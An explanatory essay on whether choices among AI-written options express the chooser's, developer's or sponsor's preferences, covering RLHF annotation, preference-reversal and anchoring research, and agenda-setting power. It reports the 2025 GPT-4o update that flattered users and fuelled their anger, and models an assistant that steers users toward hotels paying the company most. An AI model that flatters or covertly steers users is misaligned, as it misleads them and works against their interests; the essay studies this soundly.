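# When people choose among AI-generated options, whose preferences are being expressed?

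## Where AI-generated options enter training and everyday use

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models, and people often choose among several texts that a model wrote. Paid workers compare two answers to the same question, and a company uses their judgments to train its next model. Users choose among drafts, plans or purchases that a chatbot suggests. Economists and psychologists have long asked what a choice reveals about the person who makes it. Language models complicate that question because earlier choices helped shape the program that now writes the options.

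Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help her decline her cousin's wedding invitation, and it offers three drafts. Draft A is a two-line apology, B is warmer and proposes a dinner in the spring, and C explains that she can't afford the flight. She clicks B, and the chatbot sends it. What does her click show about what she wanted?

She chose B over A and C that day. The three drafts were her option set, or menu, meaning the options she could see and choose from at that moment. Her click gives no information about anything outside that set, such as whether she had thought of a dinner before she read about one, whether she would still have chosen B if a fourth draft had mentioned the old quarrel between them, or whether she would rather have phoned.

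Chance also partly determined which drafts the woman could choose from. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of finishing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". "Right", "around" and "back" are all plausible, so there is some randomness in what the model writes, and the same question can get different answers. If the woman had asked a minute later, she might have received three other drafts.

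### Whose preferences could show in the pick

The woman's choice may express her own preferences, but it may also express the developer's. The company that built the model set goals for its training, and those goals made some kinds of draft likely and others rare. If the company wanted a tactful, conciliatory assistant, that may be why she was offered a draft like B. Developers publish some of these goals, OpenAI in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution for Claude. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), how much effort each company puts into making its models follow its document is a major unknown.

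A sponsor would be a business that pays to have its product included among the options or placed near the top. No business has a commercial stake in a wedding refusal, but an airline would have had one if the woman had asked for flights. ChatGPT carries advertising. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* directs readers to a page on "Ads in ChatGPT" and promises not to share their conversations with advertisers. This is a reason to keep sponsors on the list, although it doesn't show that advertisers buy places among the options.

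A model's own statistical leanings can also affect which option is chosen, even if nobody intended them. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures one such leaning, a tendency to choose by position. Language models chose between two options, then chose again after the options swapped positions. A model that chooses by content would switch positions along with the options. The models always did so when one option was better outright, but they stuck to the same position in 14% of the paired layouts when each option had its own advantage, and in 42% when the two were equally good. It is hard to see whose preference that could express. The models in this experiment only chose between options, but an assistant that marks one of its three suggestions as "recommended" both writes the options and chooses among them.

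### How comparisons train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give responses that people judge favourably. It is now only one part of the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Developers also train the model on examples of good answers and on problems where a computer can check the result, such as mathematics. RLHF is most useful where no such check is possible. Lambert illustrates this by asking which of two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better.

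The developer typically has a model write two or more answers to a prompt, called candidate responses. This is usually the model being trained or a close relative, because comparisons of its own output are more useful for training it than comparisons of other models' text. An annotator, a person (usually paid) who judges responses to produce training data, then picks the best one. When there are two candidates, this judgement is called a pairwise comparison. For the first ChatGPT, OpenAI randomly selected model-written messages from its trainers' conversations with the chatbot, sampled several alternatives to each, and had the trainers rank them.

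The developer uses many such judgements to fit a reward model, a second model that learns to score any response. The language model then writes many new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. An annotator therefore never sees most of the responses that her picks help to promote. Lambert points out that the response she picks is often just better than the alternatives on the screen, and that all of them may have been wrong.

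An annotator's understanding of her task depends on her instructions. Lambert (2023), in *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, asked annotators for "whatever answer you personally find more useful", on a slider from 1 (A is much better) to 8 (B is much better). The slider has no midpoint, so an annotator who thinks two answers are tied must choose 4 or 5, which records a slight preference. Developers have commonly reduced such ratings to A or B before fitting the reward model, so that a 5 counts as much as an 8.

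Other developers have asked annotators for something closer to obedience. OpenAI's researchers wrote of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they screened prospective annotators partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, with 75% as a soft cut-off. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Steve Coyne (2026) uses this case to distinguish three roles annotators can play. In the first, which he calls extension, annotators stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case, and a designer who disagrees with a choice may overrule it. In the second, annotators supply evidence, either about a fact or about what their community thinks. In the third, they have authority, and their verdict counts because they are a representative group of the public, a sort of "mini-legislature".

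These jobs call for different people and different questions, and developers have not always told annotators which job they are doing. OpenAI's annotators had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that an annotator given that instruction can't tell whether to apply company policy, her own understanding of the words or her community's standards. The data may therefore mix all three kinds of judgment, and a single click doesn't show which kind the annotator made.

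The result depends on developers' decisions as well as people's picks, because developers combine several reward signals and choose how much each one counts. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, whose training included a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Users who tried it before release had seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it despite the unease of some of its expert testers. It began to withdraw the update three days after the rollout finished. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) blames a combination of changes that weakened the company's main reward signal, and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The users' feedback conflicted with OpenAI's stated goals, and OpenAI made the final decision.

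AI models increasingly do the annotating in place of people. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and one from an AI model less than a cent. Leading developers still buy human comparisons and regard them as a competitive advantage, but how they balance the two kinds is not public. When a model does the comparing, people's preferences enter earlier, for instance through written principles that the model must apply.

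### From picks to scores

To turn picks into scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It rests on the assumption that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their two scores. If r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B, then

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the chance that an annotator picks A is 50%. If A scores one point more than B, it is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A gap of two points gives 88%, and three gives 95%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so a one-point gap can separate two excellent drafts or two terrible ones. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until the formula gives high probabilities to the picks annotators made.

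A 73% chance of picking A could mean that every annotator picks A about three times in four, or that 73 annotators in a hundred always pick A and the other 27 never do. Both groups produce the same proportion of picks and therefore the same score gap, although more than a quarter of the second group firmly prefers the other option.

The same idea extends to longer menus, where each option's chance of being chosen is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. If drafts A and C of the wedding message score 0 and draft B scores 1, B has a 58% chance and the other two have 21% each, so B is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as A. Without C, B's chance rises to 73% and A's to 27%, but B is still about 2.7 times as likely as A.

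Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) means that adding or removing a third option does not change the preference between two others. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the condition that, for any two messages, the ratio of their probabilities of being chosen must be the same in every menu that contains both.

The condition is often false for text. Xu and colleagues imagine a program that guesses a person's favourite pet, in a population where half the people love dogs and half love cats. When the options are "dog" and "cat", half the people choose each. If "feline" is added and all three words have equal scores, the formula predicts that a third of people will choose each word. In fact, the dog lovers would still choose "dog", and the cat lovers would split between "cat" and "feline". Since almost any message has close equivalents, Xu and colleagues conclude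 that human choices among texts violate the condition. The error is not pronounced with ordinary pairwise comparisons, but it matters more when a developer changes the number of options or the training method.

### Picks in everyday use

The sequence is shorter outside training. A user asks for something, the assistant proposes options, the user picks one, and the assistant acts on it, for example by sending a message, booking a room or changing code. Some current assistants have a built-in tool for asking the user multiple-choice questions during a task.

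The user's pick can reveal different things from an annotator's because their situations differ. She knows her cousin and will live with the consequences, while an annotator typically judges answers to a stranger's question and moves on to the next pair. She can also ignore the menu and type something else. Her pick takes full effect immediately, while an annotator's merges with thousands of others before it influences anything.

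The two settings overlap. ChatGPT has at times shown users two responses and asked which they prefer, with a note that the choice will help improve it. *Stupid Feature*, a complaint on OpenAI's user forum, describes two answers that were practically the same except for a capital letter. The user wrote that at other times both answers were wrong, but they still had to choose one. In either case, the click is recorded as a preference, though the user denies having had one. This is a single user's anecdote, but candidate responses often do resemble each other.

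Ordinary conversations can enter training too. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), the company may train on what individual users write unless they opt out, but by default it does not train on what business customers write unless they opt in. The woman's exchange about the wedding could therefore slightly influence which drafts other reluctant guests are offered.

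### Four answers

The question of whose preferences such a choice expresses has four main answers, and a person could consistently hold more than one.

The choice reveals a preference the chooser already held. The woman wanted a warm refusal before she saw any drafts, and she could show that by choosing from the menu.

The chooser forms her preference while choosing. She had no view on spring dinners until she read draft B. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators, too, often construct preferences on the spot from whatever cues are present.

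Whoever or whatever writes the options decides most of the outcome. The woman had no part in narrowing all the messages she might have sent to the three she chose from.

A preference shaped by the options can still be the chooser's own, since most of people's tastes come from outside influences. Whether it is her own depends on how the influence worked and whether she would stand by the preference if she understood that influence.

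## Whether a preference exists before the choice

Many economists have assumed that choices express preferences people already hold, while many psychologists have argued that people often work out their preferences as they choose. Researchers can't observe preferences directly, so those on both sides have tested how consistent people's choices are, mostly using bets, household goods and unpleasant noises.

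### Preferences that come first

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on what people choose, without guessing what goes on in their heads. This approach, known as revealed preference, requires choices to be consistent. If the woman declining the wedding picks draft B when draft A is also available, she shouldn't pick A on another day when B is available too, unless her situation has changed. A person whose choices all pass tests like this behaves as if she were following a fixed ranking, and an economist can work out much of it from her choices.

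A person's choices can be consistent even if she had no ranking in mind beforehand. But economists who use choices to judge what is good for people must also assume that if she chooses B over A, she is better off with B. A company that trains a model on people's picks relies on a similar assumption.

Real people sometimes choose A on Monday and B on Tuesday. Random utility theory allows for this by adding noise to a stable value. If v_A is how much a person values A, and e_A is a random error that changes from one choice to the next, she picks A whenever

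v_A + e_A > v_B + e_B

If each pick reflects a person's fixed values for the options plus random error, one standard assumption about the errors gives exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. With enough picks, the errors average out. If a person picks A over B 73% of the time, A will win the majority of 25 separate picks about 99% of the time. This works only if the errors are independent. If the screen layout pushes every pick towards B, collecting more picks only makes the developer more confident in a wrong value.

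In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), Charles Plott, an economist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), proposed the discovered preference hypothesis to explain why people's choices often look inconsistent in experiments. It holds that people have coherent preferences, but that their choices may not reflect them when a task is unfamiliar. With practice and something at stake, people find out what they want, and their choices become more stable. On this view, an annotator's first fifty comparisons could be a poor guide to her preferences even if the next five hundred are a good one. Plott had already conceded in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets* that direct tests can reject the theory of rational choice, but he argued that economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much.

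The best evidence for Plott's hypothesis comes from field experiments that the economist John List ran in the early 2000s with people who trade sports cards and memorabilia. List gave each person one of two collectibles at random and offered to swap it for the other, so about half should have wanted to swap. Ordinary visitors to the card show mostly kept whatever they had, a tendency psychologists call the endowment effect. Professional dealers and visitors who traded often were much more willing to swap.

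List's results suggest that experience can remove a distortion. They are weaker evidence that people have a stable ranking, because people with no preference between the two objects and no attachment to either would also swap about half the time.

### Preferences made on the spot

The opposing view takes its name from psychologist Paul Slovic's *The construction of preference* (1995). The paper starts from procedure invariance, the principle that two logically equivalent ways of asking about a person's preferences should put her options in the same order. Experiments had repeatedly shown that they don't. Slovic asked in what sense preferences exist if the order depends on how somebody asks, and answered that people often construct them during the questioning. Simon (2008) traces a comparison popular with researchers of this school, that preferences are more like the product of architecture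 than of archaeology.

The decision researchers John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson described how people might construct a preference. People have several strategies for choosing, and they switch between them depending on how much time they have, how much effort they want to make and how the options are laid out. They can weigh up everything, look only at the feature that matters most to them, or rule out options until one is left. The woman with the wedding invitation might choose a different draft with each strategy. If she is in a hurry and looks only at length, she takes the two-line apology. If she rules out anything that might sound cold, she takes B, and if she looks for the draft that gives her cousin a proper reason, she takes C. Her general values, such as kindness and honesty, could stay the same throughout and still not determine which draft she picks.

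Members of this school can accept that people have some preferences. The dispute is over how often people have one definite enough to decide the choice in front of them.

### The bet people choose and the bet they price higher

Slovic's own evidence went back to work with the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had students judge the same bets in two ways. One pair offered these two bets:

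- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1 (the safe bet)
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2 (the long shot)

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students, who weren't playing for money, picked one bet from each of several such pairs. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Someone who would rather play the safe bet ought to ask at least as much for it as for the long shot. But 127 of the students asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had picked the safe bet. Only 29 ever made the opposite mistake of picking the long shot and asking more for the safe bet.

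After each pick between bets, the students rated how strongly they preferred it, from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). The average was 2.94, and it was just as high for the picks they later contradicted, so the contradictions didn't come from indifference. A strong rating on an annotator's slider therefore doesn't guarantee that she would give the same ranking if asked in another way.

Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people attend to different things in the two tasks. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually not far enough. To choose between two bets, they can compare chances with chances and losses with losses. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets fitted this account. Differences in the possible losses correlated strongly with which bet students chose (0.82), while the ratio between the prizes correlated with which bet they priced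 higher (0.55) but not with their choices (-0.03). One student said that his valuation of the long shot "changed because it wasn't being compared with something".

Random error can't explain this pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested that explanation by supposing that every student had a true preference and sometimes misreported it, with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. No proportion of students truly preferring the safe bet would fit the results. The closest is an even split, which would make the two kinds of mismatch equally common. In the first experiment, students chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and chose the long shot but priced the safe bet higher in 3.1%. Repeating either question many times would only have made each of the two conflicting answers more precise.

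In a third experiment, 14 students got practice, reminders of their earlier answers and real winnings that depended on a roulette wheel. Six always reversed in the predicted direction and five sometimes did. One student, whose interview Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, chose a 35-in-36 chance of 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of 1,600 points all three times. Yet he finally priced the safe bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550, let him exchange it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and buy the safe bet back for 400. He would then have neither bet and 150 fewer points, and the experimenter could repeat the trades.

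The experimenter explained this trick, known as a money pump, to students who wouldn't otherwise change their answers. Of the 11 she interviewed, six changed something after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about the money pump, and two insisted that their original answers were right. Plott could cite the nine who became more consistent on reflection as support for his view. But they changed their answers under pressure from someone who had told them what was wrong with them, so it's hard to know whether they had discovered their preferences or just made their answers consistent.

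Students playing for small sums might also be unrepresentative. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, including with bets that lose money on average.

### Attempts to make the reversals disappear

In 1979 Plott and his colleague David Grether tried to discredit these findings as applied to economics. They used real payments and tried to rule out many other explanations, including misunderstanding, indifference and participants behaving oddly because they knew the experimenters were psychologists. The reversals persisted, and Collins and James (2015) describe them as robust to all of these variations.

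Later work did reduce the number of reversals, roughly as Plott's hypothesis predicts. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) compared individual decisions with decisions in markets, and varied the incentives, repetition and feedback. Collins and James attribute reversals to a combination of noise and the form of the question. If they are right, a stable value with random error partly explains reversals, but a developer still has to know how the form of the question affects the choice.

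### Prices that depend on a social security number

A preference reversal is a conflict between two answers from the same person. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tested whether people have a definite value in mind even when they give only one answer.

In one experiment, researchers showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, chocolates and two bottles of wine. Each student wrote down whether they would buy each product for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. Either answer might lead to a real purchase. The digits acted as an anchor, an irrelevant number that pulls answers towards it. For the keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95% of students valued the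 keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one.

Ariely and colleagues suggest how the two results fit together. Suppose a student starts with only a vague range, $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and $10 to $50 for the rare one, and her number is 25. That price falls inside both ranges, so she could accept or refuse it for either bottle. If she accepts it for the ordinary one, she has to value the rare one above $25 to be consistent. Her later answers then agree with an accidental first one, and an economist who saw only the later answers would conclude that she had known what she wanted from the start. The three researchers call this coherent arbitrariness.

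In their next experiment, 132 students and recruiters first heard 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream through headphones, so they knew what they were valuing. Two groups were then asked, hypothetically, whether they would listen again for 10 cents or for 50 cents, and a third group was not asked. Over nine rounds, everyone named the smallest payment they would accept to hear 10, 30 or 60 seconds more. In each round, a computer drew a random price. If it was higher than the person's figure, she heard the noise and received the computer's price, so she had no reason to name anything but her true minimum. People who had been asked about 50 cents wanted 59.6 cents on average, and those who had been asked about 10 cents wanted 39.8. Everyone wanted more for longer noises, and the gap between the groups remained after nine rounds.

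This counts against Plott's view, because these people had heard the noise and were answering repeatedly for money, though nine rounds in 25 minutes is far less practice than a card dealer gets over a career. Auctions didn't remove the effect of the starting figure either. When students bid against one another in groups of six to eight, the bids within each group converged, but the levels differed widely between groups. Groups that had started with a figure of 10 cents earned an average of 8 cents per noise, and groups that had started with a dollar earned 59 cents.

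That result also makes the success of Grether and Cox harder to interpret. Ariely and colleagues point out that bidders in those earlier markets adjusted their bids in response to the market price. People who copy the going price will become more consistent whether or not they have discovered anything about themselves.

The anchors' effect had limits. In another version, students took an anchor from their social security numbers and named the payment they would want for listening to noises lasting up to ten minutes. Those with higher numbers asked for $5.76 on average and those with lower numbers for $3.55, but both groups ranked the noise about the same in a list of annoyances that included missing a bus and having a blood test. In a further experiment, the anchor had no significant effect on whether students would rather hear the noise or have a finger squeezed in a vise. But an anchor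 could change a trade-off that didn't involve money. People who had first considered one minute of noise as an alternative to drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade were willing to stand 82 seconds of it to avoid the drink. People who had first considered three minutes were willing to stand 162 seconds.

This evidence suggests that people are much less sure how much they value something than which of two things they like better. Annotators and chatbot users mostly compare options, which is easier, so their answers may be more reliable than the prices in these experiments. However, the students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments show that a choice between two options can conflict with other things the same person says about those options.

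### How well the anchoring results have held up

Later experimenters found smaller effects. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis) found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated the experiment with the scream on 116 students in Bologna. Students who started with 50 cents asked for 29% more than those who started with 10, compared with 50% more in the original experiment. The 29% difference was not statistically significant, and it vanished unless the researchers capped very high answers, as Ariely and colleagues had done. The data from the original experiment are lost, so nobody can compare the two in detail.

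Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied in the Data Colada blog post *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that the Bologna results were entirely consistent with the original study and that calling them a failure to replicate was a mistake. Maniadis and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the ranges of uncertainty in the two studies probably overlap. A single small experiment can't distinguish an effect half the size of the original from no effect.

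Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) pooled 53 studies in *Anchoring in Economics* and found a moderate anchoring effect, smaller than the early reports. Paying people for accurate answers made no discernible difference, which counts against the idea that they would find their true valuations if they tried harder. But anchors had more influence when they weren't obviously random. Some participants may have treated the number as a hint about what the thing was worth, which would be a reasonable use of the number rather than an arbitrary one. The evidence supports a moderate version of coherent arbitrariness, in which an irrelevant number shifts people's valuations without determining them.

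### Dispositions that wait for an option

In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow* (2008), Itamar Simonson, a marketing professor at Stanford, accepts that people often construct preferences but argues that the constructionists overstate their case. He thinks much of the evidence shows only that people find it hard to judge absolute values and trade-offs, and so rely on whatever comparison is available.

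Ariely and colleagues describe an experiment in which people assessed two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district. The other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drink-driving. People who assessed the candidates separately favoured the one with the clean record, and people who saw them side by side favoured the one with more jobs. The participants may have cared about jobs and drink-driving all along but not known whether 5,000 jobs was a lot.

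Simonson also believes in inherent preferences, which don't come from the context and can lie dormant until the person meets something that suits them. A guest reading a hotel's pillow list may not know whether she likes a "medium" pillow until she has slept on one. Similarly, the woman declining the wedding may always want to soften a refusal, even though it hadn't occurred to her to propose a dinner. If so, reading draft B brought out a preference she already had. According to *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on Simonson's article, he also complains that experimenters have often picked methods that make construction effects as likely as possible, at the expense of realism.

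*Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) defends the view that preferences are constructed, arguing that a constructed preference can be stable and that Simonson never makes clear what "inherent" means. It also points out that construction can affect the experience people are judging. If the description of the pillow changes how well the guest sleeps, her verdict in the morning also depends on the context. A more basic problem is that anything people turn out to like can easily be attributed to a dormant preference. The idea is testable only if it implies that people will respond to the same option in the same way across different menus or descriptions, for instance.

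### What each view predicts

Steady answers to a repeated question fit all of these views, since people will give them if they hold a stable preference or if they remember their first answer and stick to it. Randomly assigning people different starting points, or asking about the same options in two forms, is more informative. If people have stable preferences and make only random errors, the average answers should agree from the beginning. Under Plott's hypothesis, the averages may differ at first but should converge as people gain experience. If the first choice sets a precedent for the rest, answers can become more consistent within each group while the averages still differ between groups.

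Familiarity matters in Plott's hypothesis because it gives people the chance to learn what they prefer. Someone who buys the same bread every week should therefore be harder to sway than someone choosing a pension for the first time. Constructionists can agree about the bread, since a habitual buyer can recall an old decision instead of making a new one. They disagree with Plott about familiar goods that people have rarely had to price or trade off, where they still expect the form of the question to affect the answer. In Simonson's view, people can respond firmly to an unfamiliar option straight away if it matches a disposition they already have. Chatbot text is hard to classify as familiar or unfamiliar, because each draft is new but the kind of message may be very familiar. Plott's hypothesis predicts that an annotator with long experience of similar answers will be more reliable than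 a beginner. If preferences are constructed, her experience may only make her quicker at applying whatever rule she adopted early on.

With changed menus, the predictions can be exact. Random utility in general is more permissive than the Bradley-Terry model, with its fixed ratios, but it still sets a limit. If B comes top among three drafts, it would also have beaten A in a menu of two, so adding draft C can take picks away from B but can't bring it any new ones. In symbols,

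P(B from A, B and C) ≤ P(B from A and B)

If adding option C to a menu raises the share of people who pick option B, stable values combined with random error that doesn't depend on the menu can't explain the increase. Marketers try to produce this increase by adding a decoy, an unattractive option that makes a similar one look better. Constructionists expect such shifts because a new option changes what people compare. Plott would expect them to fade with experience, along with the pull of a default, the option a person gets if she does nothing.

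Simonson's position implies that menus influence people most when they find the options hard to evaluate, and least when one option matches something they already care about. It also implies that a person can choose consistently from a poor menu for years without her or anyone else learning what she would have liked best.

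## How much power lies in writing the options

Charles Plott, the economist behind the discovered preference hypothesis, once belonged to a large flying club that had to choose a fleet of aircraft for its members. Members disagreed strongly, and the club was going to decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and another member, Michael Levine, had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. They got the fleet they wanted and later tested the method on groups in the laboratory. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) conclude that within certain limits, which they couldn't yet specify, it seems possible to control a group's decision "by controlling only the agenda".

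Agenda power is the influence a person gains over an outcome by deciding which options others can choose from and in what order. Before the club met to vote, discussions had already cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred. The number of options removed overstates a chatbot's influence when it offers three drafts of a message, because it leaves out nearly every possible message but nobody would have wanted most of them. A fairer measure is how far the outcome is from what the chooser would have picked if she had seen every option.

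Whoever sets a club's agenda can exploit disagreements among its members. A single user has no other members to disagree with, so any power over her must come from another source.

### Take it or leave it

Whoever writes the options gains power when the chooser's alternative is bad. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) imagine an official, such as a school superintendent, who proposes a budget that voters can only approve or reject. If they reject it, a fallback set by law takes effect, perhaps last year's budget or no budget at all. The official, called the agenda setter, wants to spend as much as the voters will allow.

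Suppose a voter's ideal budget is $4 million, and she dislikes overspending exactly as much as underspending. If the fallback is zero, she will accept anything up to $8 million, which is no further from her ideal than zero is, so the setter proposes $8 million. If the fallback is $3 million, she will accept only up to $5 million. If it is $4 million, she will reject any increase. In general, the setter can get twice her ideal minus the fallback, so each million added to the fallback lowers the budget he can get by a million.

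The voter's "yes" to $8 million is sincere, since she doesn't prefer having no schools. But her vote doesn't show that she wanted to spend that much, and in fact she wanted to spend half as much.

Romer and Rosenthal's general rule is "The worse the status quo, the greater this threat". They illustrate it with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge whatever the state of the old one. But when a setter controls the proposal, voters will approve a more expensive bridge if the old one is worse. If the old one is bad enough, they will approve a bridge so expensive that every voter would have preferred a cheaper one.

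Romer and Rosenthal warned that zero-base budgeting, which the US Congress was then considering, could strengthen government agencies. Agencies would have had to justify their spending from nothing every five years, and legislators who didn't want to lose a programme altogether would have had to accept whatever the agency proposed. They also suggested testing the rule in Oregon, where the law tied the fallback for each school district's budget to what the district had spent in 1916. Districts that spent little in 1916 should, other things being equal, have been spending more sixty years later.

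A chatbot user's fallback is to write the message herself, ask for more drafts or try another chatbot. A fluent writer with plenty of time will reject any draft that isn't close to what she wants. Someone hurrying to write in her third language may send a draft she doesn't much like, and her click will look the same as if she had liked it. An annotator who must choose one of two answers and can't reject both has no fallback.

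### Steering by questions

*Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) describes a second source of power, which works on a user who doesn't yet know what is available. Suppose she wants a hotel. The assistant asks a question that sorts the hotels into groups, such as "beach or city centre?" She can tell how good each group is on average, but not how good each hotel is, and she picks the group with the highest average. The assistant then splits that group with another question, and so on until she picks a group with only one hotel. The company behind the assistant earns a different amount from each hotel.

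Suppose four hotels are worth 10, 6, 5 and 1 to her, and the company earns most from the second. The assistant asks whether she wants the second hotel or something else. The other three average 5.33, so she takes the second, worth 6, and the conversation ends. If the company had earned most from the first hotel, the assistant could have asked about that one, and she would have taken it.

Under the paper's definition, a user regrets a choice if a group she turned down was on average at least as good as everything she is then offered, and better than some of it. This user has no regret, because she turned down a group that averaged 5.33 and got 6. The group included the hotel she would have liked best, though she never finds that out. The definition gives her only weak protection because it doesn't count that loss.

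The assistant couldn't have steered her to either of the other two hotels, because both are worth less than 5.5, the average of all four. Whenever a question splits a group of hotels, at least one part has an average at least as high as the whole group's, and she always picks the part with the highest average. The average of her remaining options therefore never falls, so she must end up with a hotel worth at least 5.5. An assistant that knows her values can get her to take any such hotel with a single question that offers it against the other three, because it is worth at least as much as their average.

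In this example, her tastes rule out two hotels and the assistant decides between the other two. Her tastes can constrain the assistant much less. Suppose there are eleven hotels, with one worth 10 to her, one worth 1 and nine worth nothing. The average is 1, the same as the value of the second hotel. Banchio and colleagues assume that ties are resolved in the assistant's favour, so it can steer her to the hotel worth 1, and she loses nine-tenths of the value she could have had.

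### An assistant that has to guess

So far the assistant has had exact information on what each hotel is worth to the user. Most of the paper concerns an assistant that has information only on what the company earns from each hotel. Banchio and colleagues calculate what share of a fully informed assistant's earnings it can guarantee, whatever the user's tastes. In the worst case, that share is 1/(n - 1), where n is the number of items.

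An example with four hotels shows where this comes from. The company earns $100 from A, B or C and almost nothing from D. The user values D at 3, one of the others at 1, and the remaining two at 0. The average is 1, so she would just accept the hotel worth 1, but the assistant can't tell in advance whether that is A, B or C. If it suggests the right one first, she takes it, because the other three also average 1. If it suggests a wrong one, she declines. The remaining three then average 1.33, which is more than the hotel worth 1, and every further question leads to D.

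An assistant that always suggested A first would earn almost nothing from users who liked B or C. If it picks its first suggestion at random, it has a one-in-three chance of success with each user, whether they like A, B or C, and no other policy can guarantee more. With eleven hotels, that chance would be one in ten. These are worst cases, and the guarantee improves when the hotels pay similar amounts. If D paid $50, the assistant could guarantee two-thirds of the best payoff, because it would earn something even when its first suggestion failed.

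For the company, the value of knowing the user is the difference between a third and the whole. An assistant that remembers her earlier trips presumably falls somewhere in between.

In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio compares a predictable assistant to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first. Some customers accept the recommendation, and others ignore it and choose for themselves. Banchio thinks this complicates the demand for full transparency, because a fully predictable algorithm is fragile. But in the model, the fragility is in the company's payoff. If that payoff is a commission, users have no reason to protect it, and random suggestions would only make the steering harder for them to notice. The model also allows for a company with a public-spirited goal, such as showing people a balanced range of sources, and the argument is stronger in that case.

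### What the user can do about it

The hotel results depend on the user seeing only averages, considering only the current question and never asking for the whole list.

Averages are a reasonable way to model how a user answers "beach or city centre?", since she can't inspect every hotel behind each answer, but a poor way to model how she chooses among three drafts on a screen, which she can simply read. Even within the model, an assistant that showed her all four hotels separately would have no influence beyond deciding which hotels to list, because she would take the one worth 10.

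A user who understood the procedure could do better without any list, by refusing once. Suppose she turns down the hotel worth 6. The other three average 5.33. If she keeps picking the best group, her average never falls, so she can't end up with less than 5.33 and risks at most two-thirds of a point. In this case she gains four points, because the best hotel is the only one of the three worth more than 5.33, so she gets it whatever the assistant asks.

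Looking ahead helps groups much less. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, give an example that would fit a flying club with three members and four possible fleets. From best to worst, the members rank the fleets like this:

- first member: Z, W, X, Y
- second member: X, Y, Z, W
- third member: Y, Z, W, X

The club has fleet Z, and the person who sets the agenda wants W. She proposes Y, then X, then W. Each time, two out of three members prefer the proposal to the fleet it would replace, so all three proposals pass if members think only about the current vote. The club ends up with W, although all its members prefer Z.

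Earlier work suggested that far-sighted voters could prevent this. They can hold the setter to X if she has to fix her list of proposals in advance. When Ali and colleagues let her choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote, she gets W again, even though everyone foresees the outcome. In the first round, the members know that approving Y will lead to W and rejecting it will lead to X, and two of the three prefer W to X. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* similarly finds that a setter has more influence over strategic voters when she can use every type of agenda common in parliaments.

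This method works because the majority has circular preferences, favoring Y over Z, X over Y and W over X, but Z over W. A person with a consistent ranking has no such cycle, so nobody can lead her from a better option to a worse one through a series of swaps she prefers. People with inconsistent preferences are more vulnerable to this, like the student in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment whose prices and choices would have let a trader take his points. The result also requires a final round. Ali and colleagues point to other models in which a group can always reconsider, which severely limits the setter's power. A chatbot user can usually reconsider too, at least until she has sent the message or paid for the room.

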